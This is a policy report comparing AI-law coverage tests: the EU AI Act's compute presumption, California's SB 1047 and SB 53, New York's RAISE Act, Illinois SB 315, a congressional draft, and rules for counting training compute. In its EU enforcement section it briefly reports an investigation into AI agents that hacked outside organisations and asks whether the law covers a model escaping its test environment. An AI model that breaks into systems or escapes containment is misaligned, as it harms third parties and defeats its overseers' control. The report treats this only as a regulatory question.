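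Signing the code is optional, but the Act's duties and the 10^25 presumption apply to companies whether or not they sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

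### Notifications and decisions on the public record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that any named developer has notified the European Commission of a model, that a rebuttal has succeeded or failed, or that the Commission has designated a model. But the first notifications probably arrived in August 2025. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected any provider that had trained, was training or planned to train a systemic-risk model for later release to notify it within two weeks of that date. Several large developers were surely in that position.

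Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list should eventually show which models the Commission has classified, but it may not include the evidence for those classifications or the arguments of a developer that tried and failed to rebut the presumption.

Developers had little pressure to be open in the first year. The Commission could decide on rebuttals and designations from August 2025, but it could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an official at the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The official was speaking about compliance in general, so the remark isn't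 evidence that any provider failed to notify the Commission.

The expert route to designation is also new. Around the start of enforcement, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting.

The first formal enforcement step came on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests from the AI Office. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead connects the figure of more than 30 companies with safety and security measures, but Mondaq's account is more detailed. The Commission has not named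 the recipients. The first group presumably includes providers of models with systemic risk, because the Act's safety duties apply only to them.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The compute threshold does not settle this, because a model can exceed 10^25 operations long before release, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines favour broad coverage, since they count a model's life from the start of its main training run. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also said that the rules cover the whole life cycle. The courts have not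 yet ruled on this interpretation.

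## Training-cost and revenue tests

Lawmakers in California and New York paired the 10^26 compute threshold with a dollar test, based on either the model's training cost or the company's revenue. A model or company usually had to meet both conditions, so the dollar test could only narrow the group that the compute threshold selected. Lawmakers used it to decide which developers above the threshold should have lighter duties or none. Except for a New York rule on models trained on another model's outputs, the dollar tests did not address dangerous models below the threshold.

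### SB 1047's $100 million condition

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's successor. Both conditions applied to the model, regardless of the company's size.

In 2024 the two conditions set nearly the same threshold. At that year's estimated price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of computation halved, the same money would buy about 2.9 × 10^26, and the bill would not cover a model until its training compute reached that total.

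A cost test raises the effective compute threshold as chips get cheaper. This keeps small developers exempt when falling prices let them train models with 10^26 operations. But cheaper chips don't make a model safer, and under SB 1047 a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could have become exempt solely because chip prices fell.

Cost is also harder to establish than a count of operations. A developer that owns its chips has no rental bill, and two developers can pay different prices for the same calculation. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained to the committee about SB 53, saying that a $100 million compute-cost threshold ignores the changing cost of compute. The bill's July 2025 text had no such threshold, but the point applies to SB 1047.

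SB 1047 also used training cost to cap penalties when a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The cap was 10% of the model's compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million in compute costs.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a bill focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The cost condition could not address this objection, since it only removed models from the bill's reach. Newsom also thought the duties were too heavy because they applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

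### New York's original test and distilled models

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 with a cost test close to SB 1047's. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, sets out the definitions. A frontier model was either of the following:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
- a model made by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

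In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less computation, so a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss it. At the 2024 price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fourteenth of that threshold. With its $5 million test, the New York legislature had covered some capable models that were cheap to train.

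The act's duties, however, applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models. The spending test made no difference for a model trained in the ordinary way, since a single such model already cost more than $100 million. But a start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, and would have had no duties until it had made 17 such models.

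So the distillation rule would mainly have covered smaller models from companies that had already trained a very expensive one. That was still useful, because such a company could otherwise have released a distilled version of its best model without the same precautions. But the rule did little about a newcomer copying the abilities of someone else's model.

The act also exempted accredited universities to the extent that they did academic research. New York later replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

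### How SB 53 acquired its revenue test

The 8 July 2025 text of SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It had no dollar test.

For the hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add a second condition to the definition of a large developer, annual gross revenues of more than $100 million in the preceding calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the California Report had described compute alone as an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, and that a revenue condition would keep the bill from burdening smaller start-ups. The committee offered no calculation of its own for the amount, but noted that Anthropic had recently referred to the same figure when describing its own proposed transparency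 framework. Anthropic had published that description nine days before the hearing.

The first reason is weak. The California Report warned that compute is a poor guide to risk, and adding a revenue condition does not make it a better one. The condition excludes some developers above the 10^26 threshold without covering any dangerous model that the threshold misses. The report also advised against generic tests of company size.

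Sparing start-ups is a better reason for the revenue condition, though few probably needed the help in 2025. The 8 July text included a finding that the 10^26 threshold captured only "highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The condition makes more sense as protection for small firms in later years, when they may be able to afford a training run of that size.

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. In its analysis for a hearing six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed the requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new threshold looks like part of a bargain, since the analysis doesn't explain why $500 million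 was the right amount, and Anthropic, the company it would place on the legislature's side of the argument, had used $100 million.

It is less clear whom the increase satisfied. Chamber of Progress had complained in July about the burden on start-ups and smaller companies, and a higher threshold reduces that burden. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had asked for a bill that focused on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and they repeated this request in September, after the increase.

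Under the July text, a company below the revenue line had no duties. The September text required every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trained or began to train a model above 10^26, to publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and respect whistleblower protections. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million, also had to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its risk assessments. The civil penalties that the committee describes apply only to large frontier developers.

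A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had the bill's full duties under both July versions, but only the basic ones under the September version. If its revenue were $50 million, it would have had full duties under the first July version, none under the second, and the basic ones under the September version. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

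| Text | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | None |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost; or distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent in total on computation for training frontier models |
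| SB 53, text of 8 July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 53, committee amendments, July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue of more than $100 million |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | For the heavier duties, revenue of more than $500 million, affiliates included |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the cost test and the revenue test can select different companies. Suppose that computation costs $70 million per 10^26 operations. A start-up with revenue of $50 million spends $140 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. New York's original act would have covered it in full, while SB 53 gives it only the basic duties. A corporation with revenue of $10 billion spends $84 million to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 gives it the full duties, while New York's original act would have given it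 none.

### Hard cases

A distilled model that is cheap to train falls outside nearly all of these tests. One whose own training took 10^24 operations and cost $1 million would be below even New York's $5 million line. A revenue test would not cover it either, because under SB 53 a company's revenue matters only once the company has a model above 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer's published framework has to cover its frontier models, so its cheap distilled models may fall outside it. How much of the larger model's computation should count toward the distilled model's total is a separate measurement question.

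An open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its model's parameters, may have little revenue because it gives away its main product. If it spent $140 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations, both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered it. The July amendments to SB 53 would have exempted it, and the final law gives it only the basic duties. This is a serious gap because a developer can't recall a model that others have downloaded and altered. Investment isn't revenue, so a closed laboratory funded by investors and with nothing to sell yet would be in the same position, though a spending test would cover both developers.

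How a law treats a small subsidiary of a large group depends on whose revenue it counts. The July amendments counted only the revenue of the "person" that trained the model, so a corporation could have avoided the bill by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with almost no sales. The September text closed this loophole by also counting affiliates' revenue.

SB 53 counts the revenue of a whole corporate group, but its compute threshold excludes the big firms from other industries that the California Report warned about. A supermarket chain that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, however large its sales. Combining the two tests does not resolve the report's other concern, about small companies with influential models.

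SB 53's $500 million revenue test uses the preceding calendar year. If a developer earned $200 million last year and its sales for this year pass $500 million in July, it does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January, so a model it releases this November needs only the basic transparency report. Likewise, a large frontier developer whose revenue falls below $500 million keeps the heavier duties until the year ends.

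The delay lets a developer determine its status for the whole year from completed accounts. The delay would have been a bigger drawback in SB 1047, which, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, required safety measures before training began. SB 53's duties apply mostly at release, but a fast-growing company can still finish and release an important model within one calendar year.

### Regulating companies instead of models

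SB 53 bases duties first on a model, then adjusts them for the company's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want to go further. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they argue that frontier AI laws should cover large AI developers instead of regulating models or their uses, which they describe as the usual options in debates about AI law. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper on 7 July 2025. Ball joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy after they wrote it.

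The duties in SB 53 show why this approach is attractive. A large frontier developer has to describe how it secures unreleased models against theft, who inside the company makes sure its procedures work, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. It also has to give staff a way to report dangers anonymously. These duties concern the whole organisation. The same security team and reporting channel serve every model the company trains, so it would be odd for the duties to start and stop with each one.

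A company test also avoids some awkward questions about what counts as a model. Developers keep altering models after the first version, and SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a new version only if it is "substantially modified". A law that covered the whole company would still need that distinction for reports on individual models, but not to decide whether the company was bound. It could also cover a large developer's distilled models, however little computation they took.

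The main objection is that a small company can produce a dangerous model. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet raised it against SB 53 in September, citing DeepSeek as an example. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued instead that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens.

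The objection covers two kinds of small company. The first trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, as a new laboratory with rich investors might. A compute threshold applies to this company but a test based only on the company does not, so the objection counts against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. SB 53 partly answers it by keeping some duties for every frontier developer. The second kind trains a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations. Newsom's veto message was mostly about this kind, which both a compute threshold and a revenue test miss.

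The July text of Wiener's bill included a finding that models from smaller companies, or from those behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be necessary. Regulating the largest companies first is reasonable if the most dangerous abilities appear first in their models and reach smaller companies' models later, but legislators will have little time to act if the delay is short.

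The industry groups proposed looking at what a model can do instead. In principle, that would address both kinds of company, but capability tests happen late in development and experts still dispute them. The groups also had an interest in which test was chosen. Their July letter asked for a bill that would not capture all large foundation models, and a test of risk would have exempted some big developers as well as covering small ones.

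Ball and Ramakrishnan have the stronger case on organisational duties. Their argument is a much weaker reason to drop model-based tests altogether, because a small laboratory with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations is easy to identify and can do as much damage as a large one.

### Staying just below the line

Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports the worry that SB 53 creates a regulatory cliff, and that developers could keep a training run slightly below 10^26 operations or structure their business to keep revenue under $500 million. It responds that the thresholds are intended to regulate only the systems that could harm society at large, without burdening everyone else. That justifies having a threshold, but it doesn't show that companies won't stay below it to avoid regulation.

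Avoiding the revenue threshold would usually cost a company more than complying. For a company near the threshold, giving up 1% of its revenue would cost about $5 million, five times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. Many of the duties also match what the leading developers already do, as Anthropic told the committee. Splitting up the company would not avoid the threshold, because affiliates' revenue counts toward it.

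The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations could trim it by 2% with almost no loss in performance, and the public would get no report on a model practically identical to one the law covers. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut 80% of the computation to stay below the threshold, which a company competing at the frontier is unlikely to do to avoid publishing some documents.

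Developers have a stronger incentive to stay under a threshold when crossing it brings much heavier duties and penalties. Under New York's original act, a developer just below the cost threshold had no duties, while one just above it could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The developer would also have had some room to dispute what its computation had cost. Under SB 53, companies below the revenue threshold still have some duties, and the maximum penalty is much smaller than New York's, so a company gains less by staying under the threshold.

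## How New York, Illinois and Congress took up California's definition

New York wrote the definitions in California's SB 53 into its own law in March 2026, Illinois followed in July, and a draft bill in Congress uses a reworded version. All three texts keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and the $500 million revenue test but attach different duties to them. To match California, New York dropped a test of its own that covered some cheaper models.

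### SB 53's definitions, element by element

SB 53 decides whom it binds through a chain of four definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces as they stand in the California code:

1. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It must meet all of these conditions, so a chess program isn't a foundation model, however much computation it took.
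2. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A second sentence says what goes into the total: the original training run, plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".
3. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.
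4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are those who control the developer, those it controls, and those under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries.

Because the third definition includes the words "intends to use", a company that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, when it has done almost none of the computation. A company that plans to stop at 8 × 10^25 becomes one only if it changes its plan or overshoots.

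SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition determines what developers have to assess and report, but not which developers the law covers.

### New York replaces its own test

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test that combined compute and training cost. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's entire text with the exact wording of California's law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in.

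Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it in 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Assembly member Alex Bores, a sponsor of the original act, introduced the amendments on 6 January, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with a new one. The New York State Senate's copy of the amending bill, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word as SB 53 does. The differences are trivial. New York's definition of a frontier developer refers to "subdivision nine of this section" where California's refers to subdivision (i), and the bill misprints the 10^26 threshold as "10º26".

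Other sections of New York's law limit it to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempt academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Gluck notes that SB 53 has neither limit.

### What New York gave up

The amendment reduced the act's scope most directly by removing the $5 million rule on distilled models. Under the original act, a leading developer that spent $6 million distilling its best model would have had the same duties for the distilled model as for the larger one. Under the amended act, the distilled model counts only if its own total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

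New York also dropped the original act's ban on large developers releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended act relies on disclosure instead, requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public.

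The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Some of the changes broadened the law. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 people, half the original New York figure, and Gluck notes that New York also dropped a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Removing the $100 million cost test brought in developers that can train a model above 10^26 operations for less. These developers now have at least the basic duties, and their number will grow as computation gets cheaper.

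### Why New York changed it

In a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Hochul said New York's law builds on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while Congress had yet to settle on federal standards. Governor Newsom had already described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

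The trade group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment for the same reason, calling it "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

The office of Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, called the act a new floor for AI safety in a press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), and described its passage as a win despite millions of dollars in lobbying by big technology firms. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the changes to the bill to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

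Hochul's signing memorandum also faulted the original bill for lacking specificity, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That criticism fits the ban on "unreasonable risk" better than the old definitions, which were already numerical.

New York had at least two motives, to match California and to lighten its own law, and adopting California's weaker law served both. The details suggest that matching California was a real aim, because Hochul accepted a definition that covered some developers the original act had left out. If she had only wanted a lighter law, she could have kept the original definitions and cut the duties.

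In bargaining over the text, the legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (California allows 15 days) and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They made almost no changes to California's definitions of who is covered.

### Illinois draws on both laws

Illinois' SB 315 reached Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June 2026, and he signed it on 6 July, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and begin annual audits.

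The enrolled text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions of frontier model and large frontier developer with only small changes in form. It defines a frontier developer more briefly, as a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power that meets the specifications.

The shorter version leaves out the words "intends to use". A developer one week into a run of 3 × 10^26 operations could argue that it is not yet training with enough computing power to be covered. The argument would probably fail, because the definition expressly covers a person who initiates training, and nobody has used 10^26 operations when training begins. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by Latham & Watkins, calls the definitions "materially identical" to California's and New York's, and concludes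 that a developer covered in either state will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it operates there.

The act's $500 million annual revenue test applies to the company and its affiliates, not the model, and a developer below that threshold still has the basic duties. The Daily Herald imprecisely described the act as applying to models that generate more than $500 million in annual revenue.

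The drafters took material from both earlier laws for the rest of the act. The whistleblower protections follow California's, since New York's act has none. The 72-hour deadline comes from New York's act, along with the requirement that large frontier developers file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. The act also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither earlier law does. California's legislature had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

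When the Illinois law was signed, its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of an opportunity to "lead the nation" rather than of alignment with other laws, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Her amendment of 19 May already contained the definitions (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had the same definition of a frontier model. Representative Daniel Didech introduced it as HB 4705. It would have let the Attorney General update the definition after considering, among other things, "thresholds used by other states in similar law". This is the clearest evidence that an Illinois legislator wanted the states' tests to stay close together, but the provision is not in the act that Pritzker signed.

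### The draft in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, carries the names of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million for a large frontier developer, but its wording differs throughout, and some of the differences are significant.

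The largest change in the congressional draft is a new revenue floor. A company would be a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has the basic duties in California, and will have them in New York and Illinois if it operates there, but it would have none under the draft.

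The draft is harsher than the state laws on companies just above the floor. The three states reserve their main civil penalties for large frontier developers, but the draft would let the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation of its transparency rules from any frontier developer. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a company with $60 million in revenue that published its transparency report ten days late could owe up to $10 million.

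Two other changes look like drafting slips. In one, the draft counts affiliates only when control runs through an intermediary, while SB 53 also counts direct control. Under the draft's literal wording, a corporation that owned its AI laboratory directly would not be an affiliate of it, so the corporation's revenue would not count. That would reopen the loophole California closed in September 2025.

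The draft also counts the computing used for any "substantial modification" of a model, whereas SB 53 counts it for "material modifications". Elsewhere, the draft defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. Some such changes require no training computation, while a long further training run might not clearly qualify unless it was fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

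A discussion draft has no legal force, and Obernolte and Trahan may well correct these points. The draft's table of contents also lists a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, so if Congress passed a version of the draft, its definition might replace the states' definitions.

### The same number, the same wording and the same effect

| Text | Compute number | Money test | Wording shared with SB 53 | Legal status |
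|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | The original | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | All three definitions, almost word for word | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Frontier model and large frontier developer, almost word for word; frontier developer reworded | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
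| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million for any duties, above $500 million for the heavier ones | Most of the same elements, reworded | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026; no legal force |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | None | In force; a rebuttable presumption |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models, as interim figures | None | The phrase that states the number, which the order used first | Revoked 20 January 2025 |

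Laws that share the 10^26-operation threshold can differ in what they require and whom they cover. Executive Order 14110 could require the developer of a model above the threshold to report confidentially to the federal government, while SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report. New York's original act used the same threshold but covered a different group of developers because it added a cost test and a rule on distillation.

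Shared wording goes further. If two laws define a frontier developer in the same sentence, a company that has worked out its status under one has nearly worked it out under the other. But shared wording doesn't give the laws the same effect, and the three states differ in several ways:

- A university that trains a model above 10^26 purely for academic research is exempt in New York. California and Illinois have no such exemption.
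- A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.
- A large frontier developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. California requires no such statement.
- Repeat violations cost a large frontier developer up to $3 million each in New York and Illinois, and up to $1 million in California.

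HB 4705 used California's definition of a frontier model but would have gone much further, prohibiting large frontier developers from using or deploying one that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York had just dropped a similar ban.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate their most advanced models in those states and nationwide. This is right about who has to comply but less accurate about what they must do. A company can still satisfy most of the differing requirements by following the strictest rule everywhere, such as reporting every incident within 72 hours.

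### Copying or a common source

Drafters in the other states may have copied SB 53, or they may have written similar texts independently because they all started from the 2023 executive order and consulted the same experts.

The shared 10^26 figure is better explained by a common source than by New York copying California. Both states took it from Biden's order, either directly or through SB 1047. New York's legislature passed its original act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and that act already used the figure, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives as 10^26 "computational operations". The phrases "a quantity of computing power" and "integer or floating-point operations" also come from the order, so their presence in a state law does not prove that anyone copied California.

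The rest of the definition can't have come from the order, which had no sentence on adding up compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, no category of frontier developer and no revenue test. The $500 million revenue threshold came out of late negotiations in Sacramento. New York and Illinois are unlikely to have arrived separately at that amount, the same treatment of affiliates and the same reference to the preceding calendar year.

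New York's bill also borrows from SB 53 in places where the drafters had no reason to imitate anyone. SB 53 opens with the finding that California is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes the same claim for New York and continues with the same words about companies large and small and the state's remarkable universities.

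California's next finding lists the benefits of AI, including "wildfire forecasting and prevention". New York's list also includes it, an unlikely choice unless the drafter was working from California's text. HB 4705's findings follow California's closely too, but they list agriculture instead of wildfires.

New York's bill also contains an incorrect cross-reference. The bill exempts from public-records law the reports on risks from internal use that developers submit under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. SB 53 puts that duty in its transparency section, which corresponds to New York's section 1421. The drafters most likely moved the duty and forgot to update the reference.

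New York's act penalizes anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. It defines a large frontier developer, but not a large frontier model. Illinois' act has the same penalty and also leaves the term undefined. Two drafters are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, and California requires no disclosure statement, so Illinois must have taken this part from New York or from a draft common to both.

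California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of ten matters. New York changed the verb to "handles", but Illinois returned to "approaches" for its own framework requirement.

The federal drafters reworded much of California's text, so the borrowing is less obvious, but their definition of a foundation model has the same three conditions in the same order. Their definition of catastrophic risk also lists the same crimes, including theft by false pretense.

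Shared advisers could still have helped spread the text. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists three outside groups as the bill's sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. If they or others advised legislators elsewhere, they may have carried the text from one state to the next, though it would still have come from California.

The New York and Illinois laws repeat a threshold of 10^26 operations that the Biden administration had chosen as a stopgap. Because the two states did not reach that figure through separate studies, the agreement between these laws is weaker evidence that it is the right place to define a frontier model. Hochul said she used California's text because a common benchmark is useful, but a different number could have served that purpose equally well.

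## What counts toward a compute threshold

Two laws with the same threshold can cover different models if they count different computing toward it. Developers do a great deal of computing between the first experiment and the finished model, so each law needs a rule for how much of it to count. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, there was no standard method for measuring training compute, and they considered how to treat work done after the main training run an important question. The European Commission has since published detailed rules on what to count, while California's SB 53 addresses the matter in a single sentence.

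### The two counting rules

In pre-training, the main training run, a model gains its general abilities from a very large body of data. Developers then train the model further. Fine-tuning uses smaller, carefully chosen data sets. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on each attempt's score.

Under a recital in the EU AI Act, the total includes the compute for every step meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. An annex to the guidelines covers particular cases, though the list may change.

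Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the compute total "shall include" the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or "other material modifications." The words "shall include" allow other items to count, but California's definitions have no annex identifying them. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) contains a nearly identical sentence, so New York's law has the same gaps.

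| Activity | Does it count toward 10^25 in the EU? | Does it count toward 10^26 under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, except for training a separate reward model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if the developer applies it |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are publicly accessible | Unclear |
| Failed runs and experiments | No, if nothing from them goes into the model | Unclear, probably not |
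| Training the larger model used in distillation | No | Unclear, probably not |
| Testing the finished model | No | Unclear, probably not |

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Synthetic data are training examples that a model has generated. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that trains on synthetic data the public can't access must count the computation used to generate them, including the computation for examples it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The computation for publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, since a provider may be unable to tell them from other public data.

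Generating samples that are later discarded can take more computation than the training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of computation and training on the ten that are kept takes 60. A developer that counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total for that step.

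SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that generates such data with one model before starting to train another could plausibly argue that the compute used to generate it is part of neither the "original training run" nor a later modification. The argument for counting this compute is that the new model could not have been trained without it.

Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of generation, because the model has to produce attempts to be scored. The state laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both generating the attempts and adjusting the model. The Commission's general rule leads to the same result. But its guidelines exclude the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts, even though a better reward model probably improves the final product.

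### Failed runs, repeated calculations and distillation

The Commission excludes computation that contributed only knowledge, such as exploratory research or a synthetic-data experiment whose results the developer discarded. The same reasoning should exclude a large failed training run if the developer reuses none of its output. If the developer restarts from a model saved during that run, the computation used to train the saved model counts, because the guidelines include the training of any existing weights that go into a new model.

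SB 53 doesn't address failed training runs. An abandoned run probably doesn't count toward the compute total of the model the developer eventually releases, because it didn't train that model. But a company that starts a large enough run is a frontier developer even if the run fails after a week.

The guidelines also exclude calculations that are repeated to save memory. Developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. Repeating all of these calculations would take about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The formula based on parameters and tokens already leaves out this repeated work, but a provider that estimates its compute from chip usage has to subtract it. SB 53 has no rule on this, and counting the repeated work could add up to a third to a model's total, which could move it across the threshold.

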